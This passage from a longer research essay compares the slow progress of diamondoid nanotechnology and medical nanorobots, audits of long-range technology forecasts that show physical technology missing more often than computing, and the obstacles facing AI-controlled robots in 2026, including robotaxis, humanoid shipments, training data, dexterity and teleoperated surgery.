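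CBN Nano, the Ottawa company that has now placed carbon on silicon, is the most useful case. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* outlines its history by quoting an AI-written summary, which is weak evidence. The start-up that became CBN Nano hired its second employee in 2009 and aimed directly at diamondoid manufacturing. In about 2019 the Canadian government agreed to contribute $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. The first intended product was a security feature for documents, which would not need medical approval.

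| Effort | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|
| National Nanotechnology Initiative, 2001 to 2026 | Nearly $47 billion | National Science and Technology Council |
| Scanning tunnelling microscopy | About £1 billion (Jones's estimate) | GiveWell |
| Jones's suggestion for making progress in the field | £10 million a year for ten years | GiveWell |
| Canadian government's support for CBN Nano | $40 million | Next Big Future |
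| Projected cost of the diamondoid plan | $1 million to $5 million a year for five years | Nanofactory Collaboration |
| Foresight Institute's revenue, 2013 | $814,135 | Open Philanthropy |
| Revenue of Freitas's institute, 2013 | $2,194 | Open Philanthropy |

Averaged over the seven years since 2019, the Canadian grant is close to the maximum annual funding the Nanofactory Collaboration had assumed it would need. By 2026 the company had published patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms. Its staff may have reached that point well before publishing, but progress was not quick.

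The dates also allow a rough estimate of how long the lack of money delayed this first step. The Ottawa effort took about 17 years to get from its first hires to published carbon structures. A similar team that started in 2001, along with the national initiative, and worked at the same pace would have published them in about 2018, some eight years earlier than the Ottawa effort did. A larger programme might have saved more time, although a team in 2001 would have had worse instruments.

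### Harder than claimed

If the main problem was technical, we would expect funded attempts to move slowly, experiments to produce surprises, and supporters to change their plans. All three happened. The company in Ottawa made slow progress, and its first tool often failed on bare silicon. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee listed error rates among the things nobody could predict. Twenty years later, the first measured error rates for placing carbon were far too high.

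Drexler had changed the plan by 2015. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he proposed starting with a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in liquid. Motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would strip protective chemical groups from chosen spots on a surface rather than carry atoms, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach at those spots. Each generation of printers would make stiffer ones, until the machinery could work without a liquid.

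Drexler explained that soft machines of this kind are hard to design but relatively easy to make, while hard machines are simple to design but their "fabrication is not yet possible". That is a significant concession from Drexler, who wrote *Nanosystems*. It also weakens the claim that nobody tried, because researchers have had public money for many years for DNA nanotechnology, the natural starting point for a printer that builds its own successor. They have made boxes and a swinging arm, but no such printer. Jones shared Drexler's preference for the soft route but told GiveWell that it was "completely unclear" how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones.

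Drexler replies that scattered laboratories can't do this work. He wanted a large team organised like a systems-engineering project, and he told Beckstead that with enough agreement and money, success within ten years would be "hard to rule out". No one has run such a project, so the claim remains untested. He also said in 2015 that he did not expect a nanofactory within a decade without one, and he was right. Adam Marblestone, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, was less hopeful. In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), he expected the work to involve many stages, with a few years between meaningful advances.

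The same disagreement appears in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a retrospective post on a discussion site. The post attributes the delay to society's inability to mount major projects, while a commenter replies that Drexler underestimated the basic science. The two explanations overlap, because technical difficulty also drives money away. Jones gave GiveWell the example of Don Eigler, one of the IBM physicists who first positioned single atoms. Eigler's work attracted investment, but the hoped-for advances did not follow and the funding shrank. Jones accepted, however, that short-term pressures and the specialised, competitive culture of American science work against grand visions. His £1 billion figure for microscopy is less persuasive, because scientists mostly use those microscopes to study surfaces, not to build on them.

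Microrobot builders had government grants and conventional manufacturing methods, and no famous chemist called their idea impossible. After thirty years, their devices for the bloodstream are still in animal tests. Medical nanorobots are much smaller and more complicated, so they would probably have been late even with better treatment from the scientific establishment.

### Easier substitutes

Freitas anticipated that other treatments would compete with nanorobots. When Nanotech.biz asked him in 2005 what medicine could do without nanorobots, he listed targeted nanoparticles, gene therapy, stem cells and tissue engineering, and agreed that they could do a lot. He expected nanorobots to do the same jobs faster and more reliably, and to be the only efficient treatment for some physical injuries.

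Other treatments have reduced the demand for medical nanorobots but have not removed it. Antibodies that block signals that restrain the immune system are now standard treatment for several cancers, and one such antibody, Keytruda, had sales of about $29 billion in 2024. But sepsis, which Freitas's microbivores were supposed to clear within hours, still contributes to roughly 11 million deaths a year.

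Substitutes had more influence on what researchers chose to work on. Jones thought the soft route had probably received more money than the hard one because it was closer to commercial uses such as drug delivery. A chemist who can put a drug in a fat particle and test it in mice within a year has little reason to spend a career on diamond gears. This helps explain the initiative's budget, but that explanation holds only because the gears were so far off.

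Microrobots face more direct competition. Several trials published in 2015 showed that pulling clots out of the brain through a catheter greatly improves recovery from some strokes. Before those results, a clot-dissolving robot had to do better than a drug that often fails. Now it has to reach clots that a catheter can't, or produce better results than a procedure that many hospitals already offer. Easier substitutes shrink the robot's market and make a convincing trial harder to design, though they don't stop anyone from building it.

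### The bottleneck for each device

We can compare the obstacles by imagining each one removed in 2005. If the FDA had waived every trial, there would still be no respirocyte to inject. If the initiative had given mechanosynthesis $50 million a year, laboratories might by now be making small diamond parts, but they would still need to assemble billions of atoms into a machine and then make trillions of copies. If Freitas had had a working nanofactory, he could have begun animal tests almost at once, and the liver's macrophages would have become the next problem. Manufacturing was therefore the bottleneck for diamondoid machines, and a shortage of money further slowed its first step, mechanosynthesis.

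The answer is different for microrobots. Without trial requirements, doctors could probably have tried some millimetre-sized ones on patients by now, but cell-sized ones would still lack the power to hold their place in flowing blood. Bionaut may have missed its dates because it was short of money, because the safety tests were demanding or because its robot wasn't ready, and the company's announcements don't show which.

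Bold type in the table marks what now holds each kind of device back.

| Stage | Diamondoid machine | Microrobot | Nanoparticle drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper design | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| Working device | **Placing atoms reliably, then mass assembly; scarce money delayed the start** | Reached, but cell-sized devices lack power and computing | Reached |
| Animal test | Not reached; immune clearance would be the next obstacle | Reached; steering and imaging limit use in the bloodstream | Reached; the liver takes up most of the dose |
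| Human trial | Not reached | **Safety evidence, uniform batches and money for trials; for cell-sized devices, propulsion as well** | Reached; many drugs help patients too little |
| Routine use | Not reached | Not reached; catheters and existing drugs set a high standard | Reached for some uses; **delivery beyond the liver limits the rest** |

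## Whether forecasts of physical technology miss more often than forecasts of computing

Medical nanorobots are only one late technology, and forecasts of other machines may fare differently. A base rate, meaning how often similar forecasts have come true, is a better guide. Several researchers have scored old technology forecasts. Most of those who compared fields found that forecasters did better on computing than on physical technology, but the scores depend heavily on who judged the forecasts and what they counted as a success.

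### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's predictions have been heavily audited, with very different results. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86% in the first two groups.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. The book predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He called predictions "essentially correct" if he thought they were only a few years away, and considered this fair because the book gave its dates by decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objects to a similar reading of his forecast that computers would disappear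 by 2010. If a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared, computers had already disappeared when he made the forecast in 2005.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to volunteers, who rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. The corresponding figures for a second group, recruited separately, were 30% and 57%. The book's predictions for 2009 have therefore scored 86%, 42% and 30%.

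Part of the difference comes from how the judge splits the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true. Counted separately, the statements give Kurzweil one success out of two, but that success was a prediction that local roads would mostly stay the same.

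Kurzweil's lowest score, 7%, comes from a blogger who checked an archived copy of Wikipedia's list of his predictions. An article repeating the 86% figure had linked to that list, but the list covers other years besides 2009, so the two scores differ in the predictions covered as well as in who judged them. The same blogger gave two other well-known futurists 3% and 10%. Futurists may really be that inaccurate, but Armstrong's volunteers gave much higher marks, which suggests that a strict standard explains a good part of the blogger's low scores.

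Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Thirty-four assessors made 3,078 judgements, of which about half were "false" and another 15% "weakly false". About a quarter were true or weakly true. Many of the misses concerned virtual reality, which depends mostly on computing. Two other statements, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, were false in 2019 and came true a few months later because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but few people had wanted to use it that way.

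A commenter on Armstrong's first audit thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology, which is plausible but only one reader's impression. A change of judges can move a score by more than 50 points, so a computing score from one audit can't be compared with a medical score from another. The useful evidence comes from audits in which the same people judged both kinds of forecast by the same rules.

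### Computing and other fields under the same judges

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists sorted the list into nine fields, including materials, aerospace, health and transport, and judged fewer than half of all the forecasts to be both good and timely. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but fewer than about half were correct in every other field.

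The 100 forecasts are spread over nine fields, an average of about 11 each. If computing had 11, a score of about 80% means nine were judged right, and judging two of those wrong would have lowered the score to 64%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the samples are too small to measure it precisely.

Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extrapolate. Kurzweil partly agrees. In his 2010 essay he wrote that his law of accelerating returns "does not apply to non-information technologies", such as men's razors, but he counted medicine as an information technology.

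The best comparison comes from military forecasting. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about the year 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten of them assessing each one. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any country had built and tested a full system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The assessors could give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti decided the score when they disagreed.

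| Category | Average accuracy | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 95% | Information |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 94% | Information |
| Command and control | 81% | Information |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 75% | Physical |
| Protection | 67% | Physical |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 66% | Physical |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 50% | Physical |

The 38 information forecasts averaged 87%, and the 43 physical ones averaged 65%. The chance of a gap this large arising by luck is about one in 230 if a half-true forecast counts as correct and one in 30 if it doesn't.

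Forecasters in the lowest category contradicted one another. One predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair can be right, so including both lowers the average whatever happens. Without these four statements, the physical group would average between about 67% and 72%, depending on how many of the four the assessors had marked correct. The gap would then shrink from 22 points to between 15 and 20.

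The two groups also overlap. The physical group includes forecasts of a missile guided by its own radar and a weapon that recognises targets automatically, both of which depend on computing. If these forecasts did well, they raised the physical group's average, and the gap between computing and purely mechanical technology may be wider than the gap between the two averages.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. But it found the same for autonomous and robotic technologies, which are physical machines, and nothing in its data explained why. Of the nine possible influences on accuracy it tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect.

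### Japan's expert surveys

The largest audit covers much more of civilian life. Roughly every five years since 1971, Japan has surveyed experts about the next thirty years of technology. The experts answer the same questions twice and see a summary of the first answers in between, so their opinions tend to converge. The surveys from 1971 to 1992 covered 4,320 topics in all, many of them repeated across surveys, and each had about 1,300 to 2,500 respondents.

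Around the end of 2009, twelve panels reviewed these topics and marked each as fully realised, partly realised or not realised (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). About 70% had been at least partly realised. Information and communication technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy had a low share. Health, medicine and life science scored high only when partly realised topics were included.

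The panels could mark a forecast as partly realised after very little progress, so a medical forecast could count as a partial success without any patient getting better. The 1992 survey included a forecast that clean energy and other measures would help to balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016. The panels marked it as partly realised seven years before that date. They gave the same mark to a forecast that scientists would explain the mechanism of ageing and apply the knowledge in therapy.

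The panels also recorded why topics failed. In medicine and health, they cited technical problems for more than 75% of the failed topics, so experts had usually misjudged the science rather than the money or the politics. In energy, transport and construction, cost was also a major reason. In computing and electronics, particularly communications, topics were more likely than in other fields to fail because another technology had done the job first, as happened with optical memory cards for digital books. These topics count as failed forecasts even though users still got a technology that works.

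The clearest medical failure is a treatment to stop cancer from spreading. Every survey from 1977 onwards put it off again.

| Survey | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

Where the table gives two dates, experts in two fields answered the question. In the ninth survey, in 2009, experts expected a drug by 2023 and general use by 2032. For three decades, experts had expected the treatment in about fifteen to twenty years, much as Kurzweil did with nanobots over a shorter period.

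Computing forecasts slipped too. The forecast date for a system to keep city traffic flowing smoothly, which is largely a problem of sensors and software, moved from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. Some advances in biology came early. Experts in the 1997 survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells by 2015, but scientists announced Dolly the sheep just after the questionnaire went out. Of the 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey had placed after 2010, the panels judged 29 at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics had come early. Medicine therefore seems hard to predict, with advances coming both early and late, whereas advances in energy and transport were more consistently late.

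### Whether the date counts

The Japanese panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year was often hard to determine. This probably makes the computing forecasts look more accurate than they were. In 1971 experts expected a worldwide, real-time network for booking travel and hotels by 1980. Yokoo counts this forecast as a success because the internet now provides such services, but a company that had planned on having the network by 1980 might have had to wait much longer.

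Mullins, who had also worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, carried out *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) for Open Philanthropy. The team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish what had happened for 435. A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

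Of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis, 36% passed. The rate was 37% for technology, 31% for energy and 18% for the economy. With only 32 energy forecasts, the difference between technology and energy is too small to mean much, and the technology category doesn't separate computers from other machines. The study therefore can't show whether physical forecasts miss more often than digital ones. It does show how far scores fall when forecasts are also judged on their dates. Mullins tested 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, and 37.5% passed.

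The forecasting method mattered more than the field. Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for those based on expert opinion. The trend-based forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time, even though much space technology is physical hardware. This supports Albright's explanation that computing was easier to forecast because forecasters had measured trends to extend. A physical technology with a long record of falling costs might be nearly as predictable, but nanorobots had no such record.

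Mullins also concluded that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. But an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened, which was true of just 236 of the 423 forecasts. Most of the others were presumably too optimistic, and they were left out of the average. The respirocyte would have been left out for the same reason.

The 30% rule also allows a wider margin for distant dates, with a window of six years in total for a ten-year forecast and eighteen for a thirty-year one. That may be why Mullins found no loss of accuracy over longer periods, whereas Fye's team, according to Kott and Perconti, found that success fell from about 38% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones.

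### Vague forecasts and easy ones

Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but was disappointed with the results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that such audits are not very informative, mainly because the original forecasts were so loosely worded. One forecast from 1964 was for a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another forecast was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or the ordinary vaccines doctors already had.

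Someone judging a vague forecast has to choose what it means, and that choice can decide the score. Mullins's researchers limited the problem by writing down standard interpretations of vague words and recording how much interpretation each forecast needed. About 41% still needed at least a moderate amount. Kott and Perconti gave their assessors a clear test of whether a technology existed, but the assessors still had to work out which technology a sentence from the 1990s referred to.

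Muehlhauser's other main complaint is that nobody knows how hard the forecasts were. Predicting in 1990 that computers would get faster was much safer than predicting a new kind of engine. If forecasters made more safe predictions about computing, its higher score partly reflects easier predictions. Mullins compared the results with a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison convincing. It would be fairer to compare each forecast with a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people from the same year, but hardly anyone collected these.

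Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and auditors sometimes removed their hedges. Kott and Perconti turned statements that a technology might be possible, if research went well, into predictions that it would exist by 2020, which is harsh on careful forecasters. Kott and Perconti also applied a more lenient test, and reported that 89% of the statements had pointed to a promising line of research that was still active. Diamond mechanosynthesis could probably pass that test today, eleven years after Freitas's deadline for it.

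None of the main audits counts the important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps their most serious limitation. A field could score high because its experts predicted only the obvious.

### The size of the gap

| Audit | Computing or information | Physical and other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | About 80% | Half or less in each field |
| Kott and Perconti | 87% | 65% |
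| Yokoo | High for full realisation | Low for transport and energy; high for health if partial success counts |
| Fye and colleagues | More accurate than average | Robotics also more accurate; other technologies less so |
| Mullins | Not separated from other technology | Energy 31%, all technology 37% |

In the two audits that give figures for both, forecasts of physical technology were less accurate than forecasts of computing by about 20 to 30 percentage points. In Kott and Perconti's audit, forecasts of information technology lost 13% of the credit and forecasts of physical technology lost 35%, or 2.7 times as much. Albright's figures imply a ratio of at least 2.5. As a rough rule, long-range forecasts of physical technology have missed about two and a half times as often as forecasts of computing. Someone who would give a software forecast an 80% chance should probably give a comparable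 physical one 50 to 60%.

That rule covers only whether a technology exists by its target date. We can't use it to estimate how many years to add to a forecast, because none of these audits compares the average delay in the two groups. The rule also averages over very different fields, and "physical" may be too broad a category to help much in forecasting a particular machine.

Forecasts of robots have done better than the average. The result from Fye and colleagues supports this, and so do the marks given to Kott and Perconti's forecasts. Six of eight assessors gave full marks to the forecast of an unmanned tank or gun, and seven of nine gave full marks to the forecast of a robotic scout vehicle. But one tested or experimental system anywhere in the world was enough to earn those marks. That matches the second development stage used for nanorobots, a working device, whereas forecasts of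 embodied AI are usually about the fifth.

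## What holds back robots controlled by AI

Embodied AI has had working devices for years. Driverless taxis operate routinely in parts of the United States, and Chinese companies ship humanoid robots by the thousand, though most don't yet do factory or warehouse work. The makers of these robots face some of the obstacles that nanorobot designers faced, but they have working machines to test.

### Cars, humanoids and control models in late 2026

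Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the furthest along. It served 14 cities in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it opened to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026). Two weeks later, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported the latest expansion.

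Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which must hurt profits. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and at least 3,600 nationwide. These figures imply an average of at most about 24 trips a day for each Californian car.

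Counts of humanoid robots are much less reliable. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three totals for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives another total, from a market research firm. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body.

| Who counted | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Reported by |
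|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | ChinaTechNews |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | Gasgoo |
| Chinese humanoid robot alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | ChinaTechNews |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 from China | 廖 |

The totals probably differ because the counters define a humanoid differently. Some include robots with two arms on a wheeled base.

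Counterpoint also broke its total down by use (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Over 60% of the robots went into entertainment, education, research and data collection, and another 19% guide visitors or serve customers in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. That figure is a better guide than the total to how many humanoids might be doing a factory or warehouse worker's job, though robots rented out to dance also do paid work. The 4,000 is still an upper estimate, since a delivered robot may sit idle or be on trial. But AgiBot, the largest maker, has robots on production lines for electronics and car parts, and a wheeled robot from another Chinese company, Galbot, passed acceptance tests at the battery maker CATL in March.

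The AI that controls such robots usually takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Its performance depends heavily on how unfamiliar the task is. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its RT-2 model succeeded in 62% of trials in situations absent from its robot training data, up from 32% for its predecessor. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence found that after training in about 100 homes, its model tidied a new home about as well as a model trained in that home. But the winner of a 2025 contest involving 50 long, simulated household chores scored only 26%, including partial credit. These results are at least a year old and probably understate what the newest models can do.

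### How the driverless-car forecast slipped

In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google had been testing working prototypes on public roads since 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brin's forecast was therefore three years too early for a small service and seven years too early for a major city. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, missed by much more when he predicted in 2019 that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

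The cars took eleven years to go from a working device to a first public service, and another six to reach 14 cities. Waymo fits its sensors and computers to cars that other companies build, so manufacturing didn't cause the delay. The prototypes could handle ordinary traffic early on, and the engineers spent most of the time on rare situations, each of which might occur once in thousands of miles. Mistakes in these situations could also be ruinous. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year.

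The forecast has only partly come true, because people still help self-driving cars. Waymo's staff, for example, advise a car remotely when it meets something unfamiliar. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, considers how often people intervene the key measure of whether self-driving succeeds. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026), he expects Waymo and Amazon's Zoox to settle the question in the United States by 2036.

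Brooks, a well-known sceptic, has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January. He expected no major American city to have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco arguably meets that description already, unless remote help disqualifies it. Brooks may therefore have been at least six years too pessimistic about this service, although he judged in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

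### Training data for physical skills

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Robots need recordings that pair what a robot saw with how its motors moved, and few of these existed before companies began making them. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data, which human operators had produced by steering robots through tasks such as folding towels. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

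Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley, doesn't expect anyone to wait that long, and he considers three quicker sources.

Simulation can produce almost unlimited data, and it already works well for robots that walk or fly. It works badly for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in friction and on how surfaces bend where they touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when it trained a robot hand in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years. The real hand could solve a Rubik's cube, but it managed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. However, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the mismatch between simulation and reality, reviews ways to reduce it, and concludes that simulation can be a cost-effective alternative to some real-world training.

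Video is plentiful too, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube. But a flat picture doesn't record exact finger positions in three dimensions, and Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to recover them in the foreseeable future.

He prefers data from robots that already have jobs. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years' worth of data in four years from its parcel-sorting machines. Like Waymo, it combines learned models with conventional engineering, so its robots are reliable enough to sell before they have learned everything. He has a commercial interest in this approach, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. But data from one company's parcel sorting can't supply the variety that a household robot needs.

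The 100,000-year figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it assumes that collection stays at one year of data per year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids and have them practise tasks. Twenty thousand robots working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of data in five years. People could also collect the data by steering robots. At $20 an hour, the 877 million hours in 100,000 years would cost about $18 billion, which is less than the roughly $20 billion that *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) gives for Tesla's capital spending in 2026. Most of those hours would be wasted if the robots kept repeating the same task, and nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do.

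Nanorobot designers also lacked data, but their shortage was mostly unlike the one robot companies face. The designers could only guess how often a tool would put an atom in the wrong place until someone built the tool. Robot companies can buy the data they lack, and every robot they ship can collect more.

### Hands and touch

Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, September 2025) argues that videos of people at work leave out what their hands feel. *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst* (Loizos, 2025) quotes his figure of about 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand and his description of learning dexterity from video as "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks also points to an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up a match and light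 it, despite being able to see normally and having decades of practice.

In September 2025, Brooks forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity would come after September 2035. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that March that useful humanoids were "not five-years-away", but only a few years away. Neither date has arrived. Both men have a stake in the answer, because Huang sells chips to robot companies and Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

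Tesla's experience supports Brooks's view that hands are difficult. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) covered the problem in September, and a month later Musk agreed that the hand was the main hardware issue. A robot finger has to be soft enough to hold delicate objects, yet survive constant rubbing without being able to heal as skin does. One of Musk's engineers added that the robot's custom gears might not be reliable.

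The nearest counterpart in nanorobotics is the chemist Richard Smalley's objection to molecular "fingers". In both cases, it is hard to calculate what happens at the point of contact, and early tools often failed there. But a robotics company can make a new finger in days and test it thousands of times, and it can choose jobs that need only a simple gripper. Brooks himself expects plenty of humanoids within fifteen years, though he thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids. Galbot's wheeled robot may be an early example.

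### What happened when surgeons took control

When a skilled person operates a robot remotely, the person supplies the judgement, so any remaining problems come from the robot's body, its tools or the connection. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) is the most demanding test of this kind so far. It used a Unitree G1, a small and fairly cheap Chinese humanoid, to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A senior surgeon sat at a console and watched through a headset while the robot copied the surgeon's hand movements, using instruments made for people.

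The team completed both operations without switching to conventional surgery. No clip applier fitted the robot, so they moved one of its arms out of the way and closed off the gallbladder's duct and artery with hand-held instruments. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The robot sometimes overheated, and the team had to reposition or recalibrate it eight times in the first operation and four in the second. In the second, some bile leaked and the liver bled a little, and the surgeon dealt with both.

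The team also compared the G1 with specialised surgical robots in laboratory tests.

| | Unitree G1 | Specialised surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to move six pegs across a board and back | 560 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Average errors in that task | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Typical error along a straight line | 1.3 millimetres | About 1 millimetre |
| Typical error around a circle | 10.4 millimetres | About 1 millimetre |
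| Delay between hand and tool | 156 milliseconds | Under 150 is desirable |

With hand-held instruments, the same 13 surgeons took an average of 878 seconds to complete the peg task, so they did better with the humanoid. Much of the error on the circle task came from software. The makers of the instruments don't publish exact dimensions, so the team had to measure them, and small measurement errors grew along the length of the tool. Better calibration could fix that, but the operators also complained that the robot's arms were too short and too weak, which calibration wouldn't change. The four people who rated the robot's readiness for the clinic gave it 2.5 out of 5.

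UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, is more favorable than the paper. It quotes one of the surgeons calling the humanoid just as precise as a surgical robot, which the circle test contradicts. It also says two humanoids performed one operation side by side, but in the paper a second robot only held the camera and some tissue for a short time. The announcement is right that the humanoid is far easier to move, since it weighs 60 pounds and a surgical system weighs about 1,800.

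*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. A remotely operated G1 held the camera while a surgeon worked on the sinuses of a cadaver. The robot was physically able to do the job with a human operator making the decisions.

These tests suggest that today's hardware can do some difficult work if the control is good enough, but that better AI alone wouldn't make a humanoid ready for an operating theatre. Remote operation also lets a company sell a robot before its AI is ready. In 2025 the company 1X took orders for a $20,000 home robot that its staff could steer through unfamiliar chores. The Zurich capsule also depends on an operator, but nobody could steer a dose of respirocytes.

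### Reliability over a working day

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. Ambi's parcel-sorting machines, which drop a parcel a few times an hour, are one example of what commercial customers accept. They have sorted over 100 million parcels in 22 years of machine time, or about 520 an hour, so three drops an hour would be a success rate of 99.4%.

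Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, published some of the best data on factory work in November 2025. Its robots had spent about 1,250 hours loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, or about 72 an hour. The target was to place more than 99% correctly. At 99%, about seven parts would be misplaced in a ten-hour shift. The forearm broke down most often, because it packs motors and wiring into a small space.

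Wear matters as much as mistakes do. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus didn't wear out after a month of use. If a $20,000 robot works around the clock and lasts a month, its hardware costs about $28 an hour, more than many factory workers earn. If it lasts a year, the cost falls to $2.30 an hour.

Small error rates also compound in mechanosynthesis, where the Ottawa team's carbon placements worked about 93% of the time. A robot's errors are easier to diagnose and repair, because a worker can pick up a dropped parcel, a camera records how it fell, and a technician can fit a new forearm. A misplaced atom may end up under thousands of others, where it would be hard to find or fix.

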